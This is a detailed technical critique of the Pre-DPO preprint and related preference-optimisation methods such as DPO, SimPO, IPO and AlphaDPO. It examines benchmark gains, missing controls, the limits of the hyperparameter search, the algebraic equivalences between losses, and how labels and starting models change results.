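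The best evidence in the preprint is that all eight LC win rates went up across the settings. If Pre-DPO made no difference and each change were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. So the two-round procedure probably scores higher than a single round. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the gains range from 1.1 to 5.0 points, and leaving out the largest lowers the average to 2.2.

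The main table gives one result per method in each setting, without confidence intervals. Some of the variation between the gains must be due to chance. The models sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the same trained model would score slightly differently on a second run. On Arena-Hard, the models always generated the most probable next token, which removes that source of variation but not the randomness of training.

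Longer answers don't explain the gains. Average response length changed by at most about 4% between the first round and Pre-DPO. In one case, with a SimPO guide on Qwen Base, it fell from 1,836 to 1,758 while the LC win rate rose by 2.5 points. The small change in length matters particularly for Arena-Hard, whose win rate isn't corrected for length here.

The choice of first-round method often mattered more than the second round. On Qwen Base, SimPO alone scores 34.7%, well above the 27.4% that Pre-DPO reaches with a DPO guide. On Llama Base, SimPO alone also scores slightly higher, 13.1% against 12.5%. In either setting, someone using DPO would have gained more by switching to SimPO and training once than by adding Pre-DPO's second round.

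In the Instruct settings, DPO instead leads SimPO by 2.5 points on Llama and 0.5 on Qwen. Pan and colleagues suggest that response length is the reason. They measured the difference in length between the two responses in each pair as a fraction of the longer response's length. The average was 0.465 in UltraFeedback's own pairs, compared with 0.296 and 0.224 in the pairs they sampled from Llama and Qwen. When the lengths differ less, SimPO's length normalisation has less to correct. The explanation is plausible, though the two setups also differ in their starting models and labels.

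### Whether outside labels could explain the gain

Within each setting, all methods used the same training labels (GPT-4's in Base, ArmoRM's in Instruct), so access to an outside labeller can't explain the difference in their results.

A second round of training may also fit the labels more closely, which would indirectly raise the score wherever the labeller and the judge have similar preferences. This is most likely in the Base settings, where both were GPT-4 models. On Arena-Hard, the average gain was smaller in the Base settings (1.7 points) than in the Instruct settings (3.5), but on the LC win rate it was larger (3.0 points against 2.1). These figures show no clear sign of such an effect, though with only four comparisons on each side, a moderate one could easily go undetected.

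### The control for extra training

Pan and colleagues acknowledge the cost of the extra round and compared Pre-DPO with DPO run for two epochs, meaning two full passes through the pairs, against the ordinary reference model:

| Starting model | DPO, one epoch: LC / raw (%) | DPO, two epochs: LC / raw (%) | Pre-DPO: LC / raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B Base | 10.5 / 12.0 | 11.0 / 12.0 | 12.5 / 13.9 |
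| Llama3.2-3B Instruct | 36.3 / 36.9 | 35.2 / 37.1 | 39.3 / 40.9 |

Running DPO for a second epoch is the right control, and many papers omit it. The extra epoch raises the LC win rate by half a point on the Base model and lowers it by 1.1 points on the Instruct model. Pre-DPO beats the two-epoch runs by 1.5 and 4.1 points respectively, so longer training alone is a poor explanation of its gain on these two models.

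However, the control covers a quarter of the main table. The experiments include no such control for either Qwen model or for SimPO guides, although a SimPO guide produced the largest gain in LC win rate (5.0 points on Llama Base). A two-epoch SimPO run on Llama Base would be the first experiment to add.

The two-epoch runs may also have had worse hyperparameters. The preprint lists the best hyperparameters for DPO, SimPO and Pre-DPO, but none for two-epoch DPO. A learning rate that suits one epoch can be too high for two, and the Instruct model's lower LC score after the second epoch is consistent with that. Pre-DPO used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ on the same model, while the best value for one-epoch DPO was 6 × 10⁻⁷.

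Even with perfect tuning, this control can't show why Pre-DPO works. The proposed reason is better weighting of the pairs, but a new reference model also changes which final model minimises the loss, so the gain could come from a looser tie to the starting model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by computing the guide's gap for every pair, then shuffling the gaps among the pairs before the second round. The gaps would keep the same distribution but no longer carry information about particular pairs. If most of the gain remained after the shuffle, better weighting would not be its source.

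A simpler experiment would continue training from the guide and also use it as the reference. All weights would begin at 0.5, and the model could still move further from where it started. If this run matched Pre-DPO, restarting from the original model would be unnecessary.

After training, Pan and colleagues computed the weight λ for every training pair, with β set to 0.01. Its mean and median were higher for Pre-DPO than for DPO, and they took this as a sign that the guide leads to better use of the data.

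Changing the reference is enough to produce that result. Suppose the first round raised a pair's gap by 40 and the second round left it unchanged. DPO's λ, measured against the starting model, is σ(−0.4) = 0.40, while Pre-DPO's, measured against the guide, is σ(0) = 0.50. Pre-DPO has the higher λ even though the final gap is the same. With a DPO guide, this will happen on any pair unless the second round raises the gap by at least as much as the first did. The higher average is therefore very weak evidence of how well either method used its data.

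### The split-data test

A further experiment asks whether the guide needs to have seen the pairs it weights. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback at random into equal halves, A and B, and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each half. They then ran Pre-DPO on each half with both of the resulting guides:

| Pairs used for the final model | Plain DPO, LC win rate (%) | Pre-DPO, guide from the same half (%) | Pre-DPO, guide from the other half (%) |
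|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

The guide from the same half did better both times, by 1.0 point on A and 0.3 on B. Raw win rates were also higher with that guide, by 0.7 points both times. Pan and colleagues conclude that a guide has more accurate information about pairs it has trained on. This fits their account of the method, but the differences are small and each comes from one pair of runs.

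This result has some bearing on the claim about additional data. When the guide is trained on the other half of UltraFeedback, Pre-DPO draws on the whole dataset, while plain DPO uses only half. That version still scored lower than the one restricted to a single half, so the guide's contribution doesn't come mainly from access to more pairs.

The plain DPO column is more troubling, because the same starting model scored 11.6% when trained on one random half of the dataset and 13.9% when trained on the other. That 2.3-point gap is nearly as large as Pre-DPO's average gain of 2.5 points in the main table.

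The 2.3 points shouldn't be used as an error bar for the main table, because part of the gap may come from one half containing better pairs by luck. In the main table, DPO and Pre-DPO use the same pairs, so that luck affects both. Full datasets should also vary less than halves. But the gap still includes randomness from training and the benchmark, which sharing pairs doesn't remove.

The variation in Pre-DPO's own gain is more relevant to the claim. With a guide from the same half, the method added 2.3 points on half A and 0.2 on half B. Either it helps much more with some data than with other data, or at least one of these figures is mostly chance. Plain DPO on half A might have scored low by chance, since the other five scores all lie between 12.9% and 14.1%. Repeating the runs three or four times with different random seeds, on a model small enough to make this practical, would have helped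 to distinguish these explanations.

### The limits of the hyperparameter search

Pan and colleagues tuned the baselines as well as their own method. First they held the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1.0. For SimPO they tried two values of β (2.0 and 2.5) with six values of the margin γ. They then tried each of the two best settings with four more learning rates. Every value they report for Pre-DPO is on the grid they used for DPO, which suggests they ran the same search for both.

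Tuning DPO and Pre-DPO separately was the right choice. On Qwen Base, DPO did best at β = 0.005, where the guide hardly affects the initial weights, while Pre-DPO did best at 0.2, forty times higher. Using the same settings for both would therefore have been unfair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* does use identical settings to compare DPO with HyPO, with β at 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and starts both from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. It presents this as a way to isolate the one change under test, which makes sense for HyPO.

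The chosen values show where the search fell short:

| Setting | DPO: best β | SimPO: best β | Pre-DPO: best β, DPO guide / SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values tried | 0.005 to 1.0 | 2.0 and 2.5 | 0.005 to 1.0, apparently |
| Llama3.2-3B Base | 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Llama3.2-3B Instruct | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.05 / 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.05 / 0.1 |

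In both Base settings, DPO's best β is the smallest value searched, and in all four settings, SimPO's best β is the largest. Better values may therefore lie outside the range. Pre-DPO's best values are all well inside it, so the range suited the new method better than it suited the baselines. Pan and colleagues tried smaller values for DPO than Meng and colleagues, who stopped at 0.01, but the Base results suggest that Pan and colleagues should have tried even smaller ones.

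Even with β at 0.005, DPO may have kept the Base models too close to the starting model. Pre-DPO also loosens this constraint, because its reference model has already moved away from the starting model. Running DPO with β at 0.002 and 0.001 would show how much of Pre-DPO's gain a lower β could reproduce with less compute. For SimPO, the missing runs are those with β above 2.5.

Better baselines wouldn't necessarily erase the gain. The baseline model is also the guide, so improving it could improve Pre-DPO too. The bias probably favours Pre-DPO, but its size is impossible to infer from the published results.

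The best learning rate was also often at the upper limit of the search, though this affected the two sides more evenly. The highest rate tried, 1 × 10⁻⁶, was best in four of the eight baseline configurations and five of the eight Pre-DPO configurations, so higher rates might have helped either side.

The description of the search lists the values but not the score used to choose between them. If that score was AlpacaEval 2, the reported results are the best of several attempts at the test itself. The baselines would have had roughly the same advantage, although Pre-DPO also uses a guide from an earlier search. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which introduces another variant of DPO, avoids this problem by taking its control settings from a separate development subset of Anthropic-HH, a different preference dataset, and fixing them before the main AlpacaEval 2 evaluation.

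### Public code and the missing replication

Other researchers have most of what they need to repeat the experiments. The repository that Pan and colleagues opened in April 2025 has training scripts for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, SimPO and Pre-DPO, built on LLaMA-Factory, a widely used training library. Its README links to both ArmoRM-labelled datasets, so nobody has to sample and label the Instruct responses again. Training takes four 80-gigabyte GPUs for the 3B models and eight for the 7B models, which is within reach of a university group.

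However, that README listed no trained models. When trained models are available, other researchers can test them again with a different judge without repeating the training. Meng and colleagues released theirs, and *LSC-DPO* includes new Arena-Hard scores for the released Llama-3-8B Base models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of the older GPT-4 Turbo. To do the same for Pre-DPO, a group without the trained models would first have to run both rounds of training itself.

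No other group seems to have published a rerun of Pre-DPO. The version in the AAAI proceedings came out in March 2026, and its abstract repeats the claim about external models and additional data word for word. In October 2026 *LSC-DPO* compared its method with ten others, including DPO, SimPO and several recent DPO variants, but not Pre-DPO. The direct comparison between DPO and HyPO used the ordinary starting model as the reference for both, so it doesn't test a guide either.

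*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) proposes a related method, Selective-DPO, which uses a reference model to decide which tokens in a response matter most. It suggests using either a larger model or a model of the same size that has already been trained with DPO on the same data. Pre-DPO uses the second kind of model as its guide, but for a different purpose. If Pre-DPO used a larger model instead, its training code could stay the same, but it could no longer claim to need no external models. The Selective-DPO paper describes the reference as a source of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Pre-DPO can be seen in a similar way, with the starting model learning from a later version of itself.

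*Select Before Use* (2026) gives broader support to the idea that the reference model matters. It introduces RewardRank, which estimates before training how well a candidate reference model already agrees with the preference data. Using the selected model as the reference raised the LC win rate by up to 67.6% over the baselines on a popular recipe for training Zephyr. This best-case figure is relative, so the same gain over DPO's score of 10.5% on Llama Base would be about 7 points. Pre-DPO's relative gains range from 2% to 38%. The large effect of choosing a different reference makes these smaller gains more believable, but it doesn't show that they come from weighting the pairs.

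## Theory: when a new method is an old one with different settings

Replacing DPO's reference model can have the same effect as changing β. When it does, the right baseline is DPO with the original reference model and the equivalent β, which researchers can derive algebraically before training. Similar algebra connects SimPO to DPO.

### How two rounds of DPO combine

The calculation assumes that the labeller's preferences follow a single reward function *r* through the Bradley-Terry model, that the data is unlimited, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Under these assumptions, DPO's solution is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and normalised.

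Suppose a first run measures against the starting model with $\beta_1$, and a second run uses the resulting model as its reference, with $\beta_2$. Both runs learn from the same preferences, so *r* is the same in both:

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta_2}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{start}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta_1} + \frac{r}{\beta_2}\right)$$

A single DPO run against the starting model reaches the same solution if

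$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta = \frac{\beta_1 \beta_2}{\beta_1 + \beta_2}$$

This formula is derived here rather than taken from a paper, although each step is standard. The closest published results cover rounds that all use the same β. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that *K* such rounds are equivalent to one round at β/*K*, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives the single step for repeated DPO.

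The case in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) is simple enough to check by hand. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, and each round adds 1/β to the log-odds of a right answer. With β = 1, a model that starts at 20% right reaches 40% after one round and 65% after two. A single round at β = 0.5 also takes it from 20% to 65%.

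The combined β is always smaller than either of the two values, so a second round weakens the regularisation towards the starting model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) accordingly treats the choice between a fixed and an updated reference model as a hyperparameter that controls the strength of regularisation.

### Pre-DPO's values in the formula

Pan and colleagues' best settings for DPO guides give these results:

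| Setting | $\beta_1$ (guide) | $\beta_2$ (second run) | Equivalent β for one run | Nearest values tried for plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B Base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |
| Llama3.2-3B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.005 and 0.01 |

Three of the four equivalent β values are close to one that Pan and colleagues tried for plain DPO. Under ideal conditions, the theory therefore predicts almost no gain over well-tuned DPO. On Qwen Base, the equivalent β is only 2% below the one plain DPO used, yet Pre-DPO's LC win rate was 2.6 points higher. If that gain is real, it must come from something the ideal conditions leave out, most obviously limited data and training steps.

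Llama Instruct is different because the second round halves the equivalent β, and the search included no values near 0.025. A smaller β can help by itself. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models and found that AlpacaEval 2 scores generally rose as β fell, until the constraint became too weak. The missing control is DPO trained for two epochs at β = 0.025, which would match Pre-DPO in both training compute and ideal solution.

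An even cheaper control needs no second round. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an identity from earlier work to estimate the solution at one β from a model trained at another:

$$\pi_{\beta/c} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{c}$$

For Llama Instruct, *c* is 2, so researchers would double the guide's change in log-probability for each response. Applying this one token at a time to generate text is only approximate, because the identity applies to whole responses. But if the combined model matched Pre-DPO, the second round of training would be unnecessary.

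The formula doesn't apply to guides trained with SimPO, which Pan and colleagues used in the other half of their experiments. SimPO's loss contains no reference model, so its solution isn't the starting model multiplied by exp(*r*/$\beta_1$).

### Limited data and unfinished training

In the ideal case, the solution depends on the reference model but not on the model from which the second run starts, so continuing from the guide would give the same result as returning to the original model. Pre-DPO's return to the original model can matter only because real training stops early.

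The equivalent β depends on how early the guide's training stops. If a labeller prefers one response with a probability of 73%, the difference in reward is 1. DPO's exact solution at β = 0.005 then widens the log-probability gap by 1/0.005 = 200, and one pass through the data probably falls well short of that. Suppose the guide has widened the gap by only 20. The exact solution for a second run at β = 0.05 adds another 1/0.05 = 20, for a total of 40, which matches the exact solution for plain DPO at β = 0.025. Stopping the guide early on Llama Base therefore raises the equivalent β from 0.0045 towards 0.05. The search for plain DPO included 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05.

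A real guide will also have changed a lot on some pairs and very little on others, in a pattern that doesn't follow the reward and that no single β can reproduce. Pan and colleagues' explanation, that the guide carries useful information about particular pairs, could be true only because of these departures from the exact solution.

Preference datasets also break the assumption of unlimited data in a more basic way, because UltraFeedback gives each pair only one label. DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so unless something else limits the gap, the minimum is at an infinite gap, whatever the value of β. In practice, the trained model depends on the roughly 480 updates in one epoch and on how learning from one pair affects the others.

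Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived the equal-β result and checked it experimentally. They used reinforcement learning to teach a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and a second reward model, trained on the first model's labels, supplied the reward.

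One run used β = 0.3 and made the current model the new reference every 200 steps. The other kept its original reference and used β = 0.06. At the point where the two runs should have the same ideal solution in theory, they had similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues also tried other fixed values of β and a schedule that lowered β in line with the formula, but neither matched the resets. They attribute this to the resets steering training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate.

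Resets did much less for DPO. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with TR-DPO, a version that periodically resets the reference to the current model:

| Model | DPO → TR-DPO, win rate (%) | Reinforcement learning without → with resets, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 → 45.5 | 62.2 → 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 → 66.6 | 68.5 → 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5 → 49.7 | 54.1 → 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6 → 73.4 | 82.5 → 82.0 |

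They suspect that DPO benefits less because it has no separate reward model whose errors the language model can exploit. The small changes fit the prediction for the ideal case, that a new reference adds little once β is well chosen. But these results are only indirect evidence about Pre-DPO, because TR-DPO never returns to the starting model. Pan and colleagues also argue that resetting the reference often makes the weights on the training pairs more uniform, which is the problem their guiding reference is meant to solve.

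### SimPO as a special case of DPO

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The description is useful, but a uniform reference alone doesn't turn DPO into SimPO.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform model gives each token a log-probability of −10.4. In the earlier invented pair, the chosen response had 50 tokens and the rejected one 30, so their totals would be −519 and −311. DPO would give the chosen response a lead of about 207 just for being longer. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would be almost zero before training began.

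Dividing by length solves this problem, because both responses then average −10.4 per token under the uniform reference, which cancels out and leaves SimPO's loss with γ = 0. SimPO adds the margin γ separately. Wu and colleagues derive it from a difference between the two responses' probabilities under the uniform reference. They justify that difference by the scores that separated chosen from rejected responses, but a uniform distribution doesn't depend on those scores.

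SimPO's margin corresponds instead to a reference model that gives every chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, always by γ/β. No real model could do this for a ranking of three or more responses. If A were 0.5 above B and B were 0.5 above C, A would be 1.0 above C, not the required 0.5. The standard datasets use one pair per prompt, so this conflict never arises in training.

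SimPO therefore makes three changes to DPO: it drops the reference, normalises for length and adds a margin. Meng and colleagues tested the last two by removing them one at a time from Mistral runs:

| Method | Mistral Base: LC win rate / Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral Instruct: LC win rate / Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
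| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |

Dropping the reference doesn't explain SimPO's lead. Without length normalisation, SimPO has a lower LC win rate than DPO in both setups, and Meng and colleagues found that it produced long, repetitive text. (The size of the drop measures length normalisation fairly only if β was searched again, since summed log-probabilities need a much smaller β than averages.)

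The margin's contribution varies by setup. On Mistral Base, setting γ to zero removes 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead in LC win rate. On Mistral Instruct, it removes only 1.2 of 5.3 points. Removing length normalisation lowers LC win rate more in both setups, by 9.6 points on Mistral Base and 13.0 on Mistral Instruct.

The table has no run that keeps DPO's reference and adds length normalisation. This method would divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, and researchers could test it with and without a margin. If it reached about 21.5% on Mistral Base, SimPO's gain would come from length normalisation and the margin. The only benefit of dropping the reference would then be the savings that Meng and colleagues measured, about 20% of the run time and 10% of the memory. A result near 15% would mean that the reference was lowering DPO's score.

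Length normalisation may help DPO less than it helps SimPO, because DPO's reference model already corrects for some of the length effect. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.34 for SimPO with it, and 0.59 for DPO.

### Families of losses

Other researchers have placed many more losses in a common family. Meng and colleagues note that SimPO is a special case of generalized preference optimization, a framework that unifies many offline methods. Several of the losses they compared give each response a score and then penalise the gap between the chosen and the rejected score:

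| Method | Score for a response | Penalty on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(π/π_ref) | −log σ(β × gap) |
| IPO | log(π/π_ref) | Squared distance from a fixed target |
| SLiC-HF | log π | Falls to zero once the gap reaches δ (plus a supervised term) |
| SimPO | log π per token | −log σ(β × gap − γ) |

The form of the penalty matters when each pair has only one label. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC-HF stops widening the gap at the margin δ. DPO and SimPO keep widening it, with gradients that shrink as it grows.

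Some members of the family are exactly equivalent to DPO with a different reference. R-DPO adds α times the difference in length between the two responses to the quantity inside σ. Multiplying the reference's probability for each response by exp(−α|*y*|/β), which favours shorter text, gives the same loss. The two losses are equal at every training step, so the equivalence doesn't depend on unlimited data or exact optimisation.

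Other claims that one method is a special case of another fail when the settings are substituted into the loss. AlphaDPO replaces the reference model with a uniform model multiplied by (π/π_ref)^α. Setting α = 0 gives SimPO. Wu and colleagues describe α = 1 as aligning with DPO, but at that setting the trained model's terms cancel, leaving β times the original reference model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, minus γ. Because they hold the new reference fixed when computing gradients, each pair keeps the same weight throughout training, whereas DPO's weights change as the model learns.

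A method that includes its baseline as a special case also has an advantage in tuning. If researchers include α = 0 in the search, AlphaDPO can always do at least as well as SimPO on the score they use for selection.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used algebra to find a control for ORPO and ASFT, two methods that normally combine supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in one stage. Writing *w* and *l* for the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the preference terms are

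$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log w - \log(1-l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} + \log\big(w(1-l) + l(1-w)\big)$$

Both preference terms contain −log *w*, which is a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, so the separate supervised term in each method may be redundant. This suggested an experiment in which the model is fine-tuned first and then trained on the preference term alone.

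The final logarithm is never positive, so ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT's loss also minimises ORPO's, which is too strong. If *w* and *l* are both 0.5, ORPO's term is 0.69 and ASFT's is 1.39. If both rise to 0.9, ORPO's stays at 0.69 while ASFT's rises to 2.41, because ORPO's loss compares the two responses and ASFT's has a separate term for each. The two losses can therefore be minimised by different models, especially when noisy labels prevent either from reaching zero.

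## Experiments that keep the method and change the data, the labels or the starting model

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues used ArmoRM to relabel the responses in their Llama 3 Instruct setting, and SimPO's LC win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. With PairRM's labels, SimPO had led DPO by 4.4 points, so changing the labeller came with about twice the gain of changing the method. Researchers can't predict an effect of this size from either loss, so they have to measure it with experiments that keep the method and change the data, the labels or the starting model.

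### Better labels for the same responses

Because the labeller picks the best and worst of five responses, a new one can change which texts the model trains on, as well as which of two texts counts as better. Meng and colleagues retrained all nine methods on the new pairs. Five of them show the range of effects (KTO, unlike the others, learns from single responses marked good or bad):

| Method | LC win rate: PairRM → ArmoRM labels (%) | Change | Arena-Hard: PairRM → ArmoRM labels (%) | Change |
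|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 → 53.7 | +9.0 | 33.8 → 36.5 | +2.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 | +7.9 | 32.6 → 35.2 | +2.6 |
| IPO | 35.6 → 46.8 | +11.2 | 30.5 → 36.6 | +6.1 |
| ORPO | 28.5 → 38.1 | +9.6 | 25.8 → 28.2 | +2.4 |
| KTO | 33.1 → 34.1 | +1.0 | 26.4 → 27.3 | +0.9 |

When both methods are trained on the new ArmoRM labels, SimPO scores 53.7% and DPO 48.2%, a lead of 5.5 points for SimPO. Comparing methods trained on different labels would give very different results. DPO with ArmoRM's labels beats SimPO with PairRM's by 3.5 points, while SimPO with ArmoRM's labels beats DPO with PairRM's by 13.4. Anyone who trains on ArmoRM's labels and copies a baseline score from the original SimPO results gains several points from the change of labels alone.

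SimPO's gain of 9.0 points can't be attributed to the labels alone, because its settings changed too. Its β rose from 2.5 to 10 and its γ from 1.4 to 3, which reduced the required lead in average log-probability per token from 0.56 to 0.30. DPO's gain of 7.9 points suggests that the labels account for most of the improvement, though the appendix lists new settings only for SimPO.

The methods also ranked differently with the new labels. KTO went from 4.6 points ahead of ORPO to 4.0 behind it, and IPO overtook DPO on Arena-Hard. SimPO's lead over DPO grew on the LC win rate but disappeared on the raw win rate, where both now score 47.5%. SimPO's answers were about 11% shorter, which explains why it does better with the length correction.

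Meng and colleagues conclude that algorithms differ less when the starting model is strong and the data is better. Their results support this only for the best four methods (SimPO, DPO, IPO and a length-regularised variant, R-DPO), whose LC win rates spanned 9.1 points before the relabelling and 6.9 after. Across all nine methods, the span grew from 17.8 to 19.8 points.

### The cost in mathematics

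A gain on AlpacaEval 2 can come with lower scores on other benchmarks. Before preference optimisation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With PairRM's labels, the figure fell to 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. With ArmoRM's labels, it fell less, to 54.5% after DPO and 55.7% after SimPO, but both scores were still at least 13 points below the original.

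After users complained about such losses, Meng and colleagues trained SimPO at lower learning rates and tested the results with a different evaluation, which gives the model no worked examples. It covered GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimisation | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
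| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling SimPO's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ raised its LC win rate by 9.1 points, as much as changing the labeller did, but lowered its GSM8K score by 19.6 points. At the lower rate, its LC win rate was 44.6%, almost exactly what it scored with PairRM's labels at the higher rate. A method may therefore lead on a chat benchmark because its developers were more willing to sacrifice other abilities, and readers can't tell unless the comparison also tests those abilities.

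In the earlier evaluation, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to SimPO had the opposite effect, raising the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% and lowering the LC win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

SimPO does not produce this trade-off with every starting model. Meng and colleagues repeated the recipe with Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model, and SimPO raised its LC win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% while its GSM8K score rose slightly, from 87.4% to 88.0%. Across three learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, the LC win rate stayed between 71.0% and 72.4%. The same loss, prompts and labeller produced very different results in the two chat models, and Meng and colleagues leave the reason open.

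### Different starting models

SimPO reaches an LC win rate of 22.0% from Llama 3 Base and 44.7% from Llama 3 Instruct, but 19.8 points of that 22.7-point gap existed before preference optimisation. SimPO added 15.8 points to Base and 18.7 to Instruct. However, it multiplied the odds of a win by 4.3 for Base and 2.3 for Instruct, so by that measure it helped the weaker model more. The same gain in percentage points therefore represents a different improvement when the starting models differ.

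The Base and Instruct setups also use different pairs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* comes closer to isolating it, because it trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs and tried the same five values of β for both. The Mistral model improved from 7.6% to 16.3%, over four times the gain of Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, which improved from 8.5% to 10.5%.

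The best β also differed. Mistral did best at 0.01, but at that value Tulu 2 scored 7.9%, below its score before training. Someone who copied Mistral's setting would have concluded that DPO harms Tulu 2, even though a β of 0.02 improves it. A baseline's settings have to be tuned again for each starting model, even if they worked very well on the last one.

The starting model can also change which method wins. SimPO's lead over DPO varies widely across the two research groups' settings:

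| Starting model | Labels | SimPO's lead over DPO, LC win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base, Meng and colleagues | GPT-4 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3 Base, Meng and colleagues | GPT-4 | +3.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B Base, Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base, Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | +9.9 |
| Mistral Instruct, Meng and colleagues | PairRM | +5.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Meng and colleagues | PairRM | +4.4 |
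| Llama 3 Instruct, Meng and colleagues | ArmoRM | +5.5 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct, Meng and colleagues | ArmoRM | +4.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B Instruct, Pan and colleagues | ArmoRM | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, Pan and colleagues | ArmoRM | −0.5 |

Pan and colleagues used the same pairs and the same search in their two Base settings, yet SimPO's lead over DPO was nearly four times as large on Qwen as on Llama. A paper that tested only Qwen would therefore make SimPO look like a much bigger advance than a paper that tested only Llama. The two models also differ in size, so the gap isn't necessarily due to model family.

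### Why DPO and SimPO change places

An experiment by Meng and colleagues partly supports Pan and colleagues' explanation, that length normalisation has less to correct in the Instruct pairs. It supplies the run missing from their main ablations, DPO with length normalisation, and also tests DPO with a margin:

| Method | Mistral Base: LC / Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral Instruct: LC / Arena-Hard (%) |
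|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 15.6 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 / 10.3 | 23.0 / 14.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |

Length normalisation can raise or lower DPO's score, depending on the preference pairs. On Mistral Base, where chosen and rejected responses often differ greatly in length, it brings DPO to within half a point of SimPO. It can therefore account for nearly all of SimPO's 6.4-point lead in that setting, even when DPO keeps its reference model. On Mistral Instruct, where the two responses have comparable lengths, it lowers DPO's score by 5.1 points.

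But SimPO still beats DPO by 5.3 points on Mistral Instruct despite those comparable lengths, so Pan and colleagues' explanation is at best incomplete.

A narrow hyperparameter search could explain the rest. Pan and colleagues tried no β above 2.5 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues used a β of 10 and a γ of 3 for Llama 3 Instruct with ArmoRM's labels. Running SimPO with those values on Pan and colleagues' public pairs would take two training runs. Until someone does this, the reversed order in the Instruct settings is weak evidence that DPO is the better method there.

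### Responses from a stronger model

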